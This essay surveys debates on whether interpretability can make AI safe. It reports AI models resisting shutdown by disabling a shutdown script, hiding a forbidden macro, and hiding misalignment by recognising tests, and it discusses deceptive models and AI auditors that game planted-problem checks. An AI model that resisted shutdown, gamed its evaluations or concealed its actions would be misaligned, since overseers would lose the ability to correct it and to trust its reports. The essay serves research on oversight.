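Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considered the comparison with biology encouraging. He argued that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. That description is fair for a network with fixed weights and a given input, but less so for an agent that searches the web and talks to people, which is the case Park had in mind.

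Such an agent's behavior depends partly on information outside it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) borrows the example of an AI that follows a recipe from a book. Researchers could not find the recipe in the AI's weights, but they might find that it follows whatever instructions it comes across, which a developer would want to know.

The small networks described earlier also show that not every trained network is irreducible. ARC calculated the error rate of its ten-parameter network with far less work than measuring the rate would have taken. Nobody has found a similarly efficient method for the 432-parameter network, which fits Park's view that prediction gets harder as systems get more complex.

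Park conceded that a system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable overall. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, and ecologists can roughly predict a forest's mix of species without knowing which tree will fill a gap. He therefore expected simple, coarse models to give reliable but limited predictions, and he preferred safety plans based on them, such as restricting what an AI is able to do. Developers can accept some of these limits, because they need to know only whether a model will sabotage their work, not which words it will write next year. But nobody knows whether sabotage can be predicted as simply as the pressure of a gas.

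### Concepts people do not have

In 2019 Olah expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, at least for a while. According to Hubinger, he liked to draw a graph of how interpretable models are at different levels of ability. The curve falls, rises and then falls again:

| Model | What its concepts are like | How easy it is to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a linear regression | A few coefficients that anyone can read | Easy |
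| Larger but still weak | Confused, because the model lacks the capacity for the right concepts | Hard |
| Up to about human ability | Crisp and familiar | Increasingly easy |
| Beyond human ability | Still crisp, but alien | Increasingly hard |

Olah's evidence for the rise came from image classifiers. He had found clearer concepts in InceptionV1 than in the older, less powerful AlexNet. The final fall was a guess. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, someone asked him where he would place AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. He said he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped people could learn such abstractions with enough effort, and he had already learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by studying what a classifier looks for. He described the downward slope as a region where learning a network's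 abstractions takes more and more effort.

Filan reviewed the argument about a year later and found the evidence weak. The classifiers seemed to use nearly human concepts, but nobody knew how the networks constructed them. When researchers searched widely enough for the image that most excites a neuron, they got bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also noted that the curve combines how easy a concept is to understand with how easy it is to recover from a network, although a concept may be easy to understand once someone has it and still be very hard to recover. People easily understand human concepts, for example, but neuroscientists cannot read them off the wiring of a brain.

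Filan used Go as a practical test. Programs stronger than the best human players had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from the moves these programs recommended. But Filan did not know of anyone who had learned something new about the game by looking inside the programs.

Later findings fit the rising part of the curve. Claude models are far more capable than anything Olah could study in 2019, and researchers have found familiar concepts in them, such as Texas and spiders. But their tools are poorly suited to detecting the fall. The J-lens shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, and people or language models label features in ordinary words. A concept with no name would probably appear as an unreadable list, a vague label or part of the reconstruction error, so researchers could pass the peak of the curve without noticing.

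Hubinger thought the fall might result only from assuming that people interpret networks unaided. With help from AI systems, the curve might level off or keep rising. Filan saw a benefit even for unaided people, since anyone who managed to understand a superhuman concept could use it in other systems.

### Segerie's critique

The arguments above concern what is possible in principle. Segerie mostly criticized what interpretability had achieved, and thought a better method existed for almost any purpose.

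One of his complaints was that interpretability explains discoveries after other people have made them. For example, researchers first noticed from test scores that a network's ability can jump suddenly long after it seems to have finished learning, and only then explained this effect, called grokking. He asked for counterexamples, and there is now at least a small one. Gao and colleagues predicted the failure on long nested lists from a circuit before they observed it.

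Segerie also criticised the plan of listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking combine many features that are harmless separately, and removing them would make the model less useful. For instance, a model might need to know the date to tell when it is being tested, but it also needs the date for ordinary work. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he added that researchers had already tried something similar with vision models and that it had not quite worked.

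His most troubling point about deception, which came from Hubinger, is that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when researchers look inside it. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but could still take the chance when it came. Better tools for reading a model's current thoughts would not reveal this risk. Researchers would have to find out how the model chooses its plans, which is much closer to the knowledge HRAD's founders wanted.

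Segerie predicted that if Google DeepMind ever discovered deception in a language model, it would probably do so by ordinary prompting. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's auditors caught the models deliberately trained as saboteurs from their behaviour alone. But when Claude Mythos Preview hid its use of a forbidden macro, descriptions of its activations pointed to a motive that did not appear in its written reasoning.

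Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar verdict. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of open problems in machine learning safety, and in 2025 he and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. They argued that scientists seldom understand complex systems by building up from the smallest parts, and that AI researchers would do better to start from a model's overall behaviour and work down.

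### Google DeepMind lowers its aim

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Instead, it would use whatever worked on specific problems that mattered for safety, and judge the results by measurement.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. It had spent much of 2024 on them and had improved the usual score, which measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a limited number of features. But nobody could say what a smaller error meant if it was still above zero. The team learned more by trying to use the features for tasks such as detecting harmful requests, and found that simpler methods worked better. Larger autoencoders also kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, so the reconstruction error was not just noise.

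The team therefore recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them. When researchers steered its activations away from that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than ordinary steering. Nanda's team notes that the pattern used for steering might itself make a model misbehave, though it thinks this unlikely here.

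Sometimes the team did not need to look at a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving a series of maths problems that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, it always complied. Palisade Research, which studies such behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the same instruction. Outsiders cannot look inside those models to find out why.

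The team answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether this amounted to giving up. It had abandoned complete reverse-engineering, but it thought its new approach made a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. It did not want everyone to stop the more ambitious work, and its members disagreed about how much of that work the field should do.

One critic saw this as part of a wider retreat among safety researchers, from trying to solve the problem to looking for small reductions in risk. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved little if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The critic feared that younger researchers would give up on understanding intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on". Another participant replied that most progress in any field comes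 in small steps, and that many people do not believe safety requires a theory of intelligence from first principles.

The Sonnet result gives each side some support. Steering repaired a test that had stopped working, and no other method was as good. But steering did not explain why the model behaved badly in those 8 per cent of cases, or give developers any reason to expect the same repair to work on the next model.

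### The case for still aiming high

Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defends the attempt as a large bet that could bring large benefits, which depend partly on how much AI will change. Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon, so it considers methods that work on current models worth developing. Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models and wants knowledge that will outlast them. He thinks many pragmatic methods are certain to fail at some point, and compares them to fixing a program by switching settings on and off until it works again, without learning what might break it.

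He also proposes starting with small models before trying to explain a frontier model. Researchers would improve their measures of interpretability, then use them to build a version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, that people could read. They would use what they learned to build a readable GPT-2, and so on. Gao sees the obstacle as partly social. A more rigorous explanation of an already explained behaviour looks no more impressive than the first, so few people want to write that paper.

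Potts also answered other doubts about the field. Some people consider AI a branch of engineering that needs results more than theories, and he replied that structural engineers need theory too, such as models of wind. Others hold that simple methods with more computing power always beat methods that depend on human insight. Potts's counterexample is how transformers keep track of word order. Early transformers used a fixed code for each position, and adding computing power would not have been enough. Researchers who studied what the models had learned designed better schemes, which helped make it possible for current models to read very long texts.

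However, Potts conceded that he could not yet point to a safety success for interpretability. He gave the example of the 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users. OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis and fixed it with better training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits to do this. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would spend heavily on behavioural tests, but would also make a long-term investment in interpretability because the tests would eventually fail.

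Potts wrote this in August 2025, and two later results partly answer him. Researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 soon afterwards, and in 2026 activation descriptions led researchers to faulty training data for Claude Opus 4.6. Both successes came from partial understanding, so they support Nanda's position at least as much as Gao's.

### Why the speed of AI progress matters

"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose researchers need two years to work out how a generation of models works. If takeoff lasts six years, they can study three generations in turn and use what they learn from each on the next, but if it lasts six months, they will not have time to finish studying one.

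Shah's view, which also came up under Hubinger's post, was that interpretability is unlikely to deliver what people want if they expect a sudden takeoff or demand a proof that a system is safe. Even a good partial explanation is not a proof. If progress is gradual, he expected ordinary engineering to work, which includes looking inside a system to see what has gone wrong. He added that the first failure must not be fatal, because engineering achieves high reliability rather than perfection.

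A sceptic in the same debate replied that gradual progress would not be enough, because competition leads companies to deploy systems they know to be flawed. Many people think social media recommendation algorithms damage public discussion, and companies still use them. Shah considered this mainly a coordination problem. Interpretability can help people notice problems in time, but somebody still has to act on them. The sceptic was happier with this more modest claim, having objected mainly to people who expected interpretability to solve alignment.

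Olah's curve also makes more sense with a gradual takeoff. Even if interpretability stopped working somewhat beyond human level, for a while people could still understand systems capable of helping them with the next stage. In a sudden takeoff, AI would pass through that part of the curve before anyone could use those systems.

### Amodei's target

In 2025, Amodei described interpretability as being in a race with AI's abilities and wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined something like a medical scan that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. He would "bet strongly" on the field reaching this within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"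 could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it does arrive that early, developers will have a working scan in time only if Anthropic meets its target.

To gain time, Amodei proposed that democracies restrict sales of advanced chips to China and use part of the resulting lead, perhaps a year or two, to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. His plan assumes that the leading companies in those democracies would all agree to wait.

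Anthropic has since made progress. It has monitored activations while training a model, and its researchers have identified a hidden objective without using the training data. But the results published by October 2026 fall well short of the target. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, for example, interpretability tools helped least with the models that were best at resisting confession.

The target is also hard to check, because researchers can count the problems a scan missed only in models where they planted the problems themselves. The reliability of any claim that Anthropic had met it would therefore depend on how similar planted problems are to natural ones.

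### Letting AI systems do the interpreting

One reason to automate interpretability is the amount of work involved. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A person who spent ten minutes on each of 30 million features, working 2,000 hours a year, would need 2,500 years. A billion would take more than 80,000 years. Researchers therefore already use language models to label features. Olah has suggested that interpretability may eventually have to rely on AI automation, and one of Gao's supporters counts on such automation when judging whether full understanding could arrive in time.

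Work published in 2026 shows that language models are useful for small, well-defined parts of the job, such as writing rules for individual weights, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had one do. They are worse at deciding what the results mean together. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor and the one that Anthropic tested on its saboteurs both collected good evidence but failed to use it. None of these systems is close to explaining a large model without help.

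Stronger systems will probably do better, which makes it more important to know whether people could trust them. Some of their work would be easy to check. If an AI proposes an explanation of a circuit, researchers can test it by swapping activations or running a compact proof, and the result does not depend on who proposed the explanation. Finding an explanation takes far more effort than testing one, so it makes sense to delegate the search even to an unreliable AI.

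Reports that something is absent are much harder to check. Suppose an AI labels 30 million features and reports that none of them concerns deceiving people. If researchers check 300 labels at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, which still allows for nearly 300,000 wrong labels. Random checks like this are good for estimating how often the AI makes honest mistakes, but they are almost useless for catching a single deliberate one, because the chance that the sample includes it is only 1 in 100,000.

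Segerie objected to automation for a different reason. He argued that an AI able to turn a model like GPT-4 into clean, readable code would already exceed human ability, and that its makers could use the code to build something even better. He thought this could set off a rapid series of improvements and so a fast takeoff, the scenario where interpretability helps least.

Hubinger hopes that people with AI assistants could keep up with alien concepts. That depends on the assistants being honest, and developers would want evidence of honesty before relying on them. Developers could use an assistant simple enough to explain, but it might not understand the concepts. They could compare reports from several assistants trained in different ways, which would help unless the assistants shared blind spots. Or they could plant known problems in a network and count how many the assistant reported.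 This is the auditing game with an AI as the player, but a capable assistant might recognise the planted problems and report only those.
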